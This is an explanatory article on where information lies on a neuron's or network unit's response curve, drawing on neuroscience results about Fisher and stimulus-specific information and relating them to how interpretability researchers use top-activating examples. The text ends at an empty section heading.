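# Where information lies on a unit's response curve, and which activation ranges interpretability should study

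## What is a response curve, and what would it mean for information to sit on one part of it?

A response curve is a plot of how strongly a unit responds, on average, as one property of the input changes. A unit here is anything whose activity is described by a single number, such as a nerve cell with its firing rate, or one of the intermediate values an artificial neural network computes. Neuroscientists usually call the plot a tuning curve. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, compare a nerve cell to a radio tuned to one station. Their classic example comes from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who found that many cells in a cat's primary visual cortex (V1, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes) fire faster or slower depending on the orientation of an edge.

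Researchers who study brains and those who study artificial networks both tend to describe a unit by the inputs that produce the responses at the top of its curve. According to a long line of neuroscience research, the sloping parts often matter more, because a small change in the input changes the response most there. Whether that is right, and whether it also applies to vision and language models, depends partly on what it means for information to be "on" a part of a curve.

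### Measuring the curve

To measure a response curve, an experimenter varies one property of the stimulus through a range of values, holds the others fixed, and repeats each value several times in random order. *Laminar Subnetworks of Response Suppression in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* describes a typical procedure. The experimenters showed a drifting grating, a pattern of moving stripes, and varied its orientation over 360° in steps of 15° or 20°. They showed each orientation for two seconds at a time, at least five times and in most cases about ten, and took the mean firing rate over the two seconds as the response. Some experimenters also show a blank screen to measure the cell's background rate, which they subtract from the other responses.

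The repeats are necessary because responses to the same stimulus vary, so the experimenter records their spread at each value as well as their mean. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, trace the spread to noise in the nervous system, the length of time over which the response accumulates, and aspects of the stimulus other than the plotted property. The curve is hard to interpret without the spread. A difference of five spikes per second between two orientations means a lot if the repeats vary by one spike per second, but very little if they vary by twenty.

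Many sensory curves are bell-shaped. Yarrow and Seriès (2015), in *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, use a formula that in simplified notation reads

f(s) = b + m · exp(−(s − s₀)² / 2w²)

where s is the stimulus value, b the background rate, m the height of the bell above the background, and w its width. The response is highest at s₀. That part of the curve is the peak, and s₀ is the unit's preferred stimulus. The flanks are the slopes on either side, where the response falls from the peak towards the background.

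Other curves are monotonic, which means that the response only rises (or only falls) as the property increases. Yarrow and Seriès give brightness, loudness and the pressure of a touch as typical cases, and use an S-shaped formula:

f(s) = b + m / (1 + exp(−(s − s₀)/w))

This curve has one flank, centered on s₀, and the highest responses lie on a plateau at one end. "Preferred stimulus" is an awkward term for such a unit, since the preferred sound would be the loudest one.

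### Populations with staggered curves

One cell's response is rarely enough to identify the stimulus. A cell whose response peaks at 90° may respond equally to edges at 75° and 105°, and Kriegeskorte and Wei point out that resolving the ambiguity requires the responses of other cells. Nervous systems typically have many cells whose curves overlap and peak at different stimulus values, an arrangement neuroscientists call a population code.

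*Inference and Computation with Population Codes* (Pouget, Dayan and Zemel, 2003) starts with a very small population code. A cricket has four neurons that respond to the direction of an air current, such as one caused by a nearby predator. Their responses peak at about 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°, and each falls to zero roughly 90° from its peak. Most wind directions therefore drive two neurons at once, and the four noisy firing rates are enough to estimate the direction to within a few degrees. V1 has far more cells, with narrower curves and preferred orientations around the whole circle.

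In a population like V1, almost any edge falls at the peak of some cells' response curves, on a flank of others', and outside the responsive range of the rest. Asking which part of the curve matters is therefore the same as asking whether the most active cells or the half-active ones matter for a given stimulus.

### Units in artificial networks

An artificial neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer and passes it through a simple function. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a small example with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, which give a sum of about 0.67. Their function, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. This neuron's activation is 0.67, while another neuron in the same layer, with a sum of about −3, has an activation of zero. In many image networks, one set of weights slides across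 the whole image and produces an activation at every position. Some researchers call the resulting map of activations a channel, and others call the whole map a neuron.

Single neurons in language models often respond in several unrelated contexts, which makes them hard to describe. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a sparse feature, has its own activation strength. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, and in all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word). One feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers still study neurons too. In *Language Model Circuits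 Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced a model's behaviour on a grammar task to a set of neurons as small as the corresponding set of sparse features.

All of these units have response curves, but an artificial network normally computes the same activation every time it receives the same input. Repeating an input therefore adds nothing, and the average has to be taken over different inputs that share one value of the property. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which can learn the length of a text's lines from its line breaks and break new lines at the right place. They averaged each sparse feature's activation at every count of characters since the last line break. Ten features had smooth curves that varied strongly with the count. For example, one was active from roughly 35 to 55 characters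 and another from roughly 45 to 65. The curves overlap so that most counts activate two features, and they widen at higher counts. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, found similar staggered features in openly available models, but only for ordered quantities that a model can compute locally from the tokens.

The spread around these averages comes from everything else that differs between the texts. It plays the same role as noise in a nerve cell, so we call it effective noise.

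### Naming a unit after its strongest response

Physiologists label columns of cells in the visual cortex by the orientation that evokes the most activity. Butts and Goldman understand the appeal of this, because high firing rates are the easiest to distinguish from background firing. Yarrow and Seriès accept the preferred stimulus as a convenient label for a cell, but warn that it is an unreliable guide to the information the cell contributes.

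Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside artificial networks, have the same habit. Feucht and Bau say that asking "what input causes this neuron to fire most strongly?" is one of the most common ways to investigate a neuron, and trace it to a 2009 proposal by Dumitru Erhan. Erhan's method starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts it step by step until the neuron's activation is as high as possible.

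More often, researchers look for real inputs. They run a large dataset through the network, record the unit's activation on each input, and read the inputs with the highest activations, which are called the unit's top-activating examples. Templeton and colleagues illustrate each feature with texts from its top 20. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) generates an explanation of each feature from its 10 highest-activating sentences, then scores the explanation using sentences that don't activate the feature as negative cases. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) describes it as common practice in work on vision models to look at the images or image regions that maximally activate a feature.

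Some researchers treat the resulting labels with caution. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) offers its labels as brief anchors for the reader, not as definitive names. A label may describe only one end of a neuron's range. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes one neuron as a speech-verb detector because its highest activations, between 3.5 and 3.9, fall on verbs such as "announced" and "whispered". But the neuron's average activation is −2.0, and its most negative values, near −7, fall mostly on "is" and "are".

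### From a position on the curve to an activation level

Arguments about flanks concern positions along the input axis, but someone inspecting a network usually starts from activation values. A bell-shaped response curve gives the activation at each input position. Butts and Goldman model a cell whose curve has a peak of 1 at 0° and a standard deviation of 30°. The table gives the curve's height at several distances from the peak, and how much the height changes across a 6° step centred on each distance.

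| Distance from the preferred stimulus | Mean activation | Change across a 6° step |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 15° | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| 30° | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| 37° | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| 60° | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 90° | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The curve is steepest at 30°, where the activation is about 60% of its maximum. Inputs on the flank therefore produce middling activations, and a list of top-activating examples for this unit would include almost none of them.

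The reverse inference, from the response to the input's position on the curve, is less safe. Suppose the same cell also responds less to faint edges than to bold ones. A middling response might then come from a bold edge on the flank or from a faint edge at the preferred orientation. Text and photographs vary in many properties at once, so a middling activation alone does not show that the input lies on the flank of any particular curve.

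### Three questions about where the information is

When people ask where the information is, they have three questions in mind: which inputs the unit's response helps to tell apart, which activation values reveal most about the input, and at which activation values the unit most affects the output. The answers can differ for a single unit.

Fine discrimination means distinguishing inputs that differ slightly, such as edges at 34° and 40°, and Fisher information is the standard measure of its precision. In Butts and Goldman's model, these two edges produce mean activations of 0.53 and 0.41, each with a standard deviation of just under 0.04 at the lower of the model's two noise levels. From this cell's response alone, an observer would confuse the edges on roughly one trial in twenty. Edges at −3° and +3° are just as far apart, but the cell can't distinguish them because they lie on either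 side of the peak and produce identical responses. Coarse discrimination means distinguishing very different inputs, or the preferred input from everything else, and the peak is best for this. The usual example is direction of motion, because edge orientations repeat every 180°. If a cell had this same curve over directions, its average response would be 1 for motion in the preferred direction and almost 0 for motion in the opposite direction.

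An activation value can also be judged by how far it narrows down the input. In the same low-noise model, Butts and Goldman found that the most informative responses are those above 1, higher than the average response at the peak. Such a response can occur only when noise raises a rate that was already high, so very few inputs could have caused it. Responses near zero are the least informative, because any input far from the peak could have caused them. An input's stimulus-specific information is the average informativeness of all the responses it evokes, and it is highest for inputs at ±37°, on the flanks. An input at the peak scores lower because it evokes very high responses only some of the time. The rest of the time it evokes responses slightly below 1, which any input across the flat top of the bell could have caused.

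The effect of a change in activation on the output depends on what comes after the unit, which the response curve does not show. Suppose a later unit increases with this one until the activation reaches 0.3, then stays constant. Small changes in activation then affect the output only below 0.3, which on average means for inputs more than about 47° from the preferred one. The best-encoded inputs would lie at ±37°, the most revealing activations above 1, and the activations where a small change matters downstream below 0.3. If the later unit instead did not respond to activations below 0.8, only strong activations would affect the output. The effect also depends on the kind of intervention. Ablation replaces a unit's activation with a fixed value, often zero. If the later unit levels off at 0.3, ablating to zero has the same effect whether the activation was 0.4 or 1, although a small change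 at either value would have no effect.

A unit may also carry information that has no effect on what the system does. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) distinguishes the information neurons encode from the information the model uses, and tests for use by altering the chosen neurons and checking whether the output changes. *MINT*, a paper on tools for analysing neural recordings, makes the same distinction for brains, where behaviour may depend on little or none of the information neurons encode about a stimulus.

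Templeton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the largest activations of their sparse features have the most impact on the model's behaviour, and for that reason found it encouraging that strong activations matched the features' descriptions well. Their claim is about effects on the output, and it could be true even of a feature that distinguishes between similar inputs only on the flanks of its response curve.

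## Why does the slope decide how finely a unit can tell similar inputs apart?

How well one unit's response separates two similar inputs depends on how far the average response shifts between them and how widely single responses scatter around that average. The slope of the response curve sets the size of the shift. An experimenter can use the slope and the scatter to calculate thresholds in degrees and compare them with an animal's performance.

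### Signal and noise for two similar inputs

Let f(s) be the unit's mean response to an input s, and let a second input be s + δ, where δ is small. The response curve is almost straight between the two inputs, so their mean responses differ by about f′(s) · δ, the slope times the distance. If the slope is 1.2 spikes per degree, tilting an edge by another 4° changes the mean response by about 4.8 spikes.

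If single responses scatter around their mean with a standard deviation σ, the ratio of shift to scatter is

d′ = |f′(s)| · δ / σ

Psychologists call this ratio discriminability, or d′ ("d prime"). Suppose that the two inputs are equally likely, that the noise is bell-shaped, and that an observer guesses the input whose mean response is closer to the observed one. The observer is then correct 50% of the time when d′ is 0, 69% when it is 1, and 93% when it is 3. The threshold used here is the difference between inputs that gives a d′ of 1, which is σ / |f′(s)|. Experimenters often choose a stricter criterion, such as 80% correct, which requires the inputs to be about 1.7 times as far apart.

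Doubling the slope or halving the noise halves the threshold. The height of the response affects the threshold only to the extent that stronger responses are noisier.

At the top of a smooth peak the slope is zero, so d′ is zero to first order. Solla (2006), in *How Do Neurons Look at the World?*, describes this as a loss of sensitivity to small changes at the peak. The response still falls slightly as the input moves off the peak, because the curve bends. But the drop shrinks with the square of the distance, so for small differences it is too small to distinguish from the noise.

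### Fisher information and the Cramér-Rao bound

Fisher information generalises this ratio. Write p(r|s) for the probability of observing response r when the input is s. After a response has occurred, its logarithm, log p(r|s), can be read as a function of s, showing how well each possible input would account for that response. If this function curves sharply around the true input, slightly wrong inputs account for the response much worse, and the true one is easy to locate. If it is nearly flat, many inputs fit about equally well. Fisher information is the average curvature:

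J(s) = −E[ ∂² log p(r|s) / ∂s² ]

where E means the average over all the responses that the input s can evoke. For an input measured in degrees, the unit of J is one over degrees squared.

With bell-shaped noise of constant size, log p(r|s) is −(r − f(s))² / 2σ² plus a constant. Its second derivative is −f′(s)²/σ² plus a term proportional to r − f(s), which averages to zero. That leaves

J(s) = f′(s)² / σ²

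Spike counts usually scatter more when their mean is higher. A common model is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently of one another at some average rate, and whose variance equals its mean. In that case log p(r|s) is r · log f(s) − f(s) plus a term that does not depend on s. Differentiating twice and replacing r by its average, f(s), gives

J(s) = f′(s)² / f(s)

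Both results equal the squared slope divided by the variance, so both are zero at a smooth peak. If the noise is Gaussian but its variance changes with the input, there is a further term, because the amount of scatter then also carries information about s. That term is usually zero at the peak too, since a variance that follows the mean is flat where the mean is flat.

Abbott and Dayan (1999), in *The Effect of Correlated Variability on the Accuracy of a Population Code*, relate discrimination to J by d′ = δ · √J, which makes the threshold 1/√J. They also state the Cramér-Rao bound, which applies to estimating the input instead of choosing between two candidates. Under this bound, any estimate of s from the response that is right on average has a variance of at least 1/J. The threshold is therefore also the smallest possible standard deviation of such an estimate. Ganguli and Simoncelli (2014),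 in *Efficient Sensory Encoding and Bayesian Inference with Heterogeneous Neural Populations*, use a version of the bound for discrimination thresholds that also holds for biased observers.

Maximum likelihood, which picks the input that makes the observed responses most probable, approaches the bound as the number of units grows. May and Solomon (2015), in *Connecting psychophysical performance to neuronal response properties I*, tested this with simulated neurons that had either bell-shaped or S-shaped curves. Given a reasonable number of neurons or spikes, the simulated thresholds were very close to those they had calculated from Fisher information. People and animals can still do much worse, because their brains may not make the best use of their neurons' responses.

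### A worked example

For example, a unit might have a bell-shaped response curve with a standard deviation of 20°, an average of 40 spikes at the peak, and no background activity. At a distance x from the peak, the mean response is 40 · exp(−x²/800) spikes, and the slope is that response multiplied by x/400. The table gives the resulting thresholds for Poisson noise and for constant noise with a standard deviation of 5 spikes.

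| Distance from the peak | Mean response (spikes) | Slope (spikes per degree) | Threshold, Poisson noise | Threshold, constant noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 40.0 | 0 | none | none |
| 10° | 35.3 | 0.88 | 6.7° | 5.7° |
| 20° | 24.3 | 1.21 | 4.1° | 4.1° |
| 28.3° | 14.7 | 1.04 | 3.7° | 4.8° |
| 40° | 5.4 | 0.54 | 4.3° | 9.2° |
| 50° | 1.8 | 0.22 | 6.0° | 22.8° |

When noise is constant, only the slope affects how finely a unit can tell similar inputs apart, so it does this best where its response curve is steepest. That point is one width (20°) from the peak, where the response is 61% of its maximum and the discrimination threshold is about 4.1°.

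With Poisson noise, the best point lies further from the peak, at √2 widths or 28.3°. The response there is 37% of its maximum, and the threshold is about 3.7°. Between 20° and 28.3°, the slope falls by 14%, but the standard deviation of the spike count falls by 22%, so the ratio of slope to noise rises. In *Where are the most informative neurons?*, Teng and Levy (2013) similarly found, using a simple model of two competing neurons, that the steepest point was generally not the best for fine discrimination and that the best point usually lay further into the tail. Across the tasks they considered, from fine to coarse, the best position could be almost anywhere between the peak and 1.4 tuning widths from it.

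Inputs that evoke at least 90% of the maximum response all lie within about 9° of the peak. They are a poor sample for studying fine discrimination because, with Poisson noise, the threshold in that region never drops below 7°, about twice the best value. The threshold is 4.3° in the region where the unit fires 5 spikes, a response that might look like a near miss.

Counting spikes for longer lowers the thresholds but doesn't move the best position, because the formula in Yarrow and Seriès multiplies the Poisson expression by the counting time. If the 40 spikes took one second and an observer counted for only a quarter of a second, J would fall to a quarter of its value everywhere. The best threshold would double to about 7.4°, but it would still occur 28.3° from the peak.

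### How the noise moves the informative range

The most informative response is 61% of the maximum under one noise model and 37% under the other, although the response curve is the same. The curve alone therefore shows that the information lies on the flanks, but not at which activation values. Finding those values requires measuring how the scatter changes along the curve.

For cortical neurons, the Poisson model is a fair first guess. Pouget, Dayan and Zemel (2000) describe the measured noise as bell-shaped, with variance proportional to the mean. If the variance is a fixed multiple of the mean greater than one, the thresholds rise but the best position stays √2 widths from the peak. Ganguli and Simoncelli caution that a variance equal to the mean fits some experiments but not others.

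Departures from the Poisson model can shift the best position towards the peak or away from it. Suppose the unit in the example also fires 10 background spikes unrelated to the input. These add noise everywhere, which matters most where the response to the input is weak. The best position moves towards the peak, to about 24° from it, where the unit fires 29 spikes out of a possible 50, and the best threshold rises to 4.6°.

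Noise that grows faster with the mean than in the Poisson model has the opposite effect. May and Solomon use a model in which a gain that varies randomly from trial to trial multiplies every neuron's firing rate. The ratio of variance to mean is then close to 1 at low rates and increases steadily with the rate. If the gain varied enough to make the variance at the peak three times the mean, and an observer of this one unit did not know the gain, the best point would be about 34° from the peak, where the mean response is 9 spikes, or 23% of the maximum.

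Abbott and Dayan analyse an extreme case, in which the standard deviation is proportional to the mean. The information then depends on the slope of the curve's logarithm. For a bell-shaped curve with no background activity, this slope keeps growing with distance from the peak, so the formula implies that inputs become more informative the further they lie into the tail, where the unit hardly responds. No real unit could behave like this, because some background noise always remains when the response approaches zero. Still, the case shows why "the flank" should not be taken to mean half the maximum activation.

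### Adding up independent units

A single unit with a blind spot at its peak would be a strange device for measuring orientation. A population does not have that problem. If the noise in different units is independent, the probability of a whole set of responses is the product of the individual probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum, so the curvatures add, and the population's Fisher information is the sum of the units' own:

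J(s) = Σ fₙ′(s)² / fₙ(s)

for Poisson noise, where n numbers the units.

Suppose that nine copies of the unit in the example have peaks 40° apart, covering all 360° of motion direction. A unit gives no information about a stimulus at its own peak, but that stimulus is 40° from the peaks of the two neighbouring units, well out on their flanks. The population's threshold there is 3.0°, compared with 2.7° halfway between two peaks. With 36 units spaced 10° apart, the threshold is 1.4° for every direction. In a numerical simulation of evenly spaced bell-shaped curves, Ganguli and Simoncelli also show that total information is nearly constant, even when the curves are only about half as wide as the gaps between their peaks.

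The 36 units in the population contribute very unequal amounts of information. For a stimulus at one unit's peak, that unit and its two nearest neighbours fire 55% of all the spikes but provide only 9% of the information. The six units whose peaks lie 20°, 30° or 40° from the stimulus, on either side, provide 75%.

The most active units locate the stimulus roughly but add little to fine discrimination, and the maximum likelihood estimate shows why. For this population, the estimate is the average of the units' preferred directions, counting each unit once per spike. The population fires about 200 spikes, so one extra spike from a unit whose peak lies 30° to the right of the estimate moves it 0.15° to the right, while an extra spike from a unit whose peak coincides with the estimate does not move it. Units still further away move it more per spike but rarely fire. Each spike scatters around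 the true direction with a standard deviation of 20°, so the average of 200 spikes has a standard deviation of 20/√200, or 1.4°, which is the Cramér-Rao bound.

Pouget and colleagues make the same point about the population vector, a simpler method that adds up the neurons' preferred directions, each weighted by the neuron's firing rate. They acknowledge that the result sounds counterintuitive, since the most active neurons get the most weight. But a neuron whose preferred direction matches the current estimate only lengthens the summed vector, and turning it takes neurons that prefer directions to either side.

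Information adds across units, so four times as many units halve the threshold. In the University of Edinburgh lecture series *Neural Coding*, Chadwick calls unlimited growth unrealistic because no stage of processing can add information about the stimulus that its input lacked. Neurons also share some of their noise, which can limit the total. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* converts the Fisher information in recordings from mice into a threshold for telling apart two directions of a drifting grating. An ideal observer of the recorded neurons would need a difference of about 15° to be right on 80% of trials. Earlier behavioural experiments with different stimuli found thresholds between 6.6° and 40° in mice.

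### Narrower curves and uneven populations

Narrower response curves are steeper, so each responding unit provides more information, but fewer units respond to any one stimulus. Whether narrowing increases the population's total information depends on how many properties the units respond to at once. According to Abbott and Dayan, if the units respond to D properties and their curves have width w in each, the information about one property is proportional to w^(D−2), because the number of responding units scales as w^D and the squared slope as w^(−2). Halving the width therefore doubles the information when there is one property and makes no difference when there are two. With three or more, broader curves provide more information.

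A population of neurons can also distinguish some stimuli more finely than others. Ganguli and Simoncelli worked out how to place a fixed number of neurons, firing a fixed average number of spikes, when some stimuli occur more often than others. They made the curves narrower where they are packed more densely, so that the overlap between neighbours stays the same. Doubling the density then quadruples the Fisher information, because there are twice as many neurons per degree and each curve is twice as steep. The population conveys the most information when the density of neurons is proportional to how often each stimulus occurs, and the best achievable threshold is then inversely proportional to that frequency.

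### Curves that only rise

The slope of a monotonic curve approaches zero on its plateau. With constant noise, the S-shaped curve of Yarrow and Seriès is most informative at its midpoint, where the response is halfway between its minimum and maximum. With Poisson noise and no background activity, it is most informative where the response is one third of its maximum. In both cases, the strongest responses are nearly useless for fine discrimination. For example, the response of a neuron sensitive to loudness can indicate that a sound is loud, but once the response reaches its plateau, it can't be used to distinguish one loud sound from another.

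A population of such units can again cover the whole range if their flanks are staggered. Ganguli and Simoncelli point out that this takes many spikes, because a strong stimulus drives every unit at once, including the many on their plateaus, which add nothing to precision. Their solution saves spikes by giving lower maximum firing rates to the units whose flanks lie at the low end of the range.

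### From the steepest point to Fisher information

Neuroscientists were interested in slopes before they used Fisher information. *Perceptual Decision Making "Through the Eyes" of a Large-Scale Neural Model* describes earlier models of orientation discrimination, by Bradley and colleagues and by Hawken and Parker, that selected the most informative point on a neuron's curve, usually the steepest. These models describe what the best-placed neuron can do but leave out the contributions of all the others.

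In 1988, Paradiso modeled orientation columns in the visual cortex and used statistical estimation theory to calculate how precise the whole population could be. A network of modest size could match human performance even with broadly tuned cells, and the threshold depended most on the number of cells. Pouget and colleagues call the study pioneering and credit it, along with Seung and Sompolinsky's *Simple models for reading neuronal population codes* (1993), with finding that the neurons that most influence an estimate are those with the stimulus on the flank of their tuning curve. Ganguli and Simoncelli trace the Poisson sum given above to Seung and Sompolinsky.

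Fisher information is a local measure, about small changes around one input. Mutual information, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the input once the responses are known, covers the whole range of inputs. Brunel and Nadal (1998), in *Mutual information, Fisher information, and population coding*, connected the two for large populations. When there are many units, the error left after reading their responses is close to bell-shaped, with variance 1/J. Subtracting the uncertainty in that error from the initial uncertainty about the input gives the mutual information:

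I ≈ H(s) + ½ · E[ log( J(s) / 2πe ) ]

where H(s) is the initial uncertainty and E now means the average over inputs. For the 36 units in the example, with all directions equally likely, this comes to about 5.9 bits, as much as it would take to identify one of roughly 60 equally likely directions without error. Multiplying the number of units by four adds one bit.

This connection makes the flanks important for more than fine discrimination. In a large population, steep curves at every input value also maximise the overall information about the input. But the approximation is accurate only when there are enough units or spikes to keep the error in estimating the input small. With a few noisy units, that error can be as wide as the response curve, and the slope at a single point is then a poor guide to how much information the responses carry.

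## When does the peak carry more information than the slope?

Neuroscientists use a measure of which inputs a unit encodes best when the input could be anything. Unlike Fisher information, this measure depends on the whole response curve. It is highest on the flanks when noise is low, and at the peak when the unit is noisy enough and few other units are available to encode the input.

### How much one response reveals

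Before a unit responds, an observer's uncertainty about the input S is its entropy, in bits:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) · log₂ p(s)

A response r changes the probabilities of the inputs. The response-specific information is the resulting drop in entropy:

i(r) = H(S) − H(S|r)

Eight equally likely directions have an entropy of 3 bits. A response that narrows them to two equally likely directions leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so it carries 2 bits of information. A response that leaves all eight equally likely carries none.

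An input's stimulus-specific information (SSI) is the average of i(r) over the responses it evokes:

SSI(s) = Σ p(r|s) · i(r)

where the sum runs over responses. DeWeese and Meister proposed the first measure in 1999, and Butts built the second on it in 2003. Averaging the SSI over all inputs gives the mutual information. The input with the highest SSI is the unit's best-encoded stimulus.

Responses above the top of the curve are the most informative. In a noisier version of Butts and Goldman's model neuron, responses at the peak average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A response of 1.3 is then over a thousand times more likely if the input is at the peak than if it is 30° away. A response of 0.6 is much less informative. Its most likely cause is an input 30° from the peak, but an input at the peak is only about nine times less likely to produce it, and an input 45° away could plausibly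 produce it too. Noise can push a middling response up from a lower mean or down from a higher one, whereas a response above the top of the curve can only have been pushed up.

### From the flanks to the peak

At the lower noise level, where the standard deviation at the peak is 0.05, a response of 0.6 practically rules out an input at the peak. The best-encoded stimuli therefore lie on the flanks, at ±37°, where the ratio of slope to noise is highest. The SSI also has a smaller maximum at the peak.

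Butts and Goldman then made the noise four times as large without changing the curve, and the best-encoded stimulus moved to the peak. Responses to background inputs now overlapped more with middling responses, so middling responses carried less information. Responses above 1 became more common, and nearly all of them came from inputs around the peak. Butts and Goldman found the same shift with two other information measures and several noise models, including Poisson noise.

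They also looked for it in measured tuning curves. An average neuron in one set of V1 recordings fired 39 spikes at its preferred orientation and 16% as many at orientations far from it. With Poisson noise, a count of 39 has a standard deviation of 16% of the mean, and this neuron encodes its preferred orientation best. For a neuron that fires three times as many spikes, the standard deviation at the peak is 9% of the mean. That neuron best encodes orientations near the steepest parts of its flanks, although its peak is nearly as informative. An average V1 neuron read on its own is therefore a counterexample to the claim that the flanks always matter most.

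The cricket's wind-sensitive neurons are less noisy. Their response curves follow the upper part of a cosine, which is steepest at its outer edges. At the noise level measured in the animal, a single neuron best encodes winds 67° to either side of its preferred direction. At three times that noise level, which Butts and Goldman suggest might occur in less orderly wind, it best encodes winds from its preferred direction.

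Butts and Goldman's analysis suggests that the symmetry of the bell does not contribute to the shift. Yarrow and Seriès attribute the shift partly to symmetry, since a middling response from one neuron leaves it unclear which flank the input is on. But the symmetry adds one bit to the uncertainty both before and after the response, whatever the response is, so the two bits cancel, and half a bell would have the same SSI and the same shift.

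### A neuron among others

Other neurons may already supply the information that one neuron carries. To allow for this, Butts and Goldman calculated the SSI of all four cricket neurons together, then again without one of them. The difference is that neuron's marginal SSI, the information it adds to what the other three provide.

At the measured noise level, the marginal SSI is highest near the steepest part of the curve. It is low at the peak, where the neighbouring neurons already provide most of the same information. At three times the noise, the maximum moves to the directions where neighbouring curves cross, and at five times it moves to the peak. For the neuron alone, three times the noise was enough to move the maximum to the peak. It takes more noise here because the other neurons average out some of it.

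The information in the whole population, by contrast, has eight maxima at low noise, near the steepest points of the four curves. When the noise is three or five times as large, the maxima lie where the curves cross rather than at their peaks. A noisy neuron can therefore contribute most at its own peak even though the population encodes other directions better.

Yarrow, Challis and Seriès (2012), in *Fisher and Shannon Information in Finite Neural Populations*, explain the two measures by imagining a population built one neuron at a time. The SSI of a neuron alone is what the first neuron adds, and the marginal SSI is what the last one adds. Because the neurons' information overlaps, a typical neuron's contribution lies between the two.

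### The task can override the noise

The discussion so far assumes that any input can occur. In many experiments, the subject chooses between only two inputs. Butts and Goldman found that in this case, which two inputs are used affects whether the peak or the slope carries more information, and matters more than the noise does.

In one simulated task, the inputs lay 3° either side of a reference angle, and the neuron provided the most information when that angle was on a flank of its response curve. This held at both original noise levels and at four times the higher one. In the other task, the inputs were opposite directions of motion, and the neuron provided the most information when one of them was at the curve's peak. Noise did not change this result either, though at low noise a wide range of directions did equally well because the neuron made almost no errors.

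The most informative part of the curve shifts from the flank to the peak only when the task involves separating an input both from its close neighbours and from everything else. Noise ruins the fine distinctions before the coarse ones. Measures that compare only two inputs at a time cannot show the shift, and Butts and Goldman say this is why earlier studies missed it.

Yarrow and Seriès looked for the spacing between two inputs at which fine discrimination becomes coarse discrimination. They define the width of a flank as the height of the curve above background divided by its steepest slope. For a bell-shaped curve this is about 1.65 times the standard deviation, so the unit in the previous section's worked example, with a standard deviation of 20°, has flanks 33° wide. In a simulated population of 81 neurons, a neuron added most information on its flanks if the two inputs were less than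 about one flank width apart, and at its peak if they were further apart. For the example unit, fine discrimination would therefore include differences of up to about 33°, which an observer might not call small.

With three or four evenly spaced inputs, some pairs are further apart than others, which makes the peak more informative relative to the slope. But the neuron still has to separate neighbouring inputs.

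### Curves that only rise

The argument for the peak depends on strong responses being rare, but on a monotonic curve every input on the plateau evokes one.

Yarrow and Seriès simulated a single neuron with an S-shaped response curve that rose from 5 to 45 spikes per second, and an observer that counted its spikes over windows of 5 milliseconds to 1 second. In 5 milliseconds, the neuron usually fires no spikes whatever the input is. A count of zero therefore provides almost no information, while a spike suggests an input on the plateau, so the SSI has nearly the same shape as the response curve. With somewhat longer counting windows, high and very low counts let the observer tell the plateau from the baseline, but an intermediate count could come from almost anywhere on the curve. The flank is then the worst-encoded part of the curve, though it becomes the best-encoded part when the windows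 are longer still.

In the middle stage, the end of the curve that covers the narrower range of inputs is more informative. If most inputs fall on the plateau, a low spike count rules out more of them than a high count does, so the neuron is most informative when it hardly fires. This does not happen with a bell-shaped curve, because most inputs usually leave the neuron near its background rate.

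In populations, a neuron again adds the most information on the flank of its response curve. With about 100 neurons and counts taken over about 100 milliseconds, the marginal SSI has nearly the same shape as the Fisher information. But if the task is to choose between two inputs more than a flank width apart, the neuron adds the most information at one end of the flank, usually the end near the baseline in large or quiet populations.

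How often each input occurs can also affect which one a unit encodes best. Near the transition between peak and flank, a bell-shaped unit's best-encoded input moves towards the more common inputs, whereas a monotonic unit's moves away from them. This effect disappears in large populations. A rare input's SSI can be slightly negative, because weak evidence for it correctly reduces the observer's confidence in a more common input and leaves the observer less certain than before.

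### How many units make Fisher information reliable

Calculating the SSI exactly becomes impractical beyond a few neurons because the number of possible response combinations grows too quickly. Yarrow and colleagues instead drew random samples of responses, which let them study populations of up to 256 neurons. Each neuron's response curve was 30° wide and, in most simulations, peaked 50 spikes per second above a background of 10.

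In populations of more than roughly 50 neurons, the marginal SSI was highest on the flanks at every noise level considered realistic, even with counting times of 10 to 30 milliseconds. The mutual information calculated from Fisher information was also close to the true value, with an error of 3.5% for 50 neurons, a 30-millisecond count and a variance three times the mean. With a 300-millisecond count, fewer than 20 neurons gave the same accuracy.

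In smaller populations, either the peak or the flanks could be most informative, depending on how long spikes were counted and, to a surprising degree, on background firing. With four neurons, no background firing and a variance equal to the mean, the flanks were best when spikes were counted for longer than about 33 milliseconds. A background of 5 spikes per second, a tenth of the response at the peak, raised that threshold to about 285 milliseconds. The same neuron can therefore be most informative at its peak just after a stimulus appears and on its flanks a fraction of a second later, when more spikes have arrived.

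The figure of 50 neurons is a guideline for this model. Yarrow and colleagues treat spike counts as continuous and bell-shaped, with negative values allowed, and they warn that this approximation is poor when counts are very low. *Are single-peaked tuning curves tuned for speed rather than accuracy?* (Lenninger, Skoglund and colleagues, 2023) simulated 600 neurons with Poisson spike counts and found that, for about the first 50 milliseconds, the error of a maximum likelihood estimate was well above the Cramér-Rao bound. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of measure, since an occasional estimate on the wrong side of the circle greatly increases the average squared error but only slightly reduces the mutual information.

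### Why short observations mislead it

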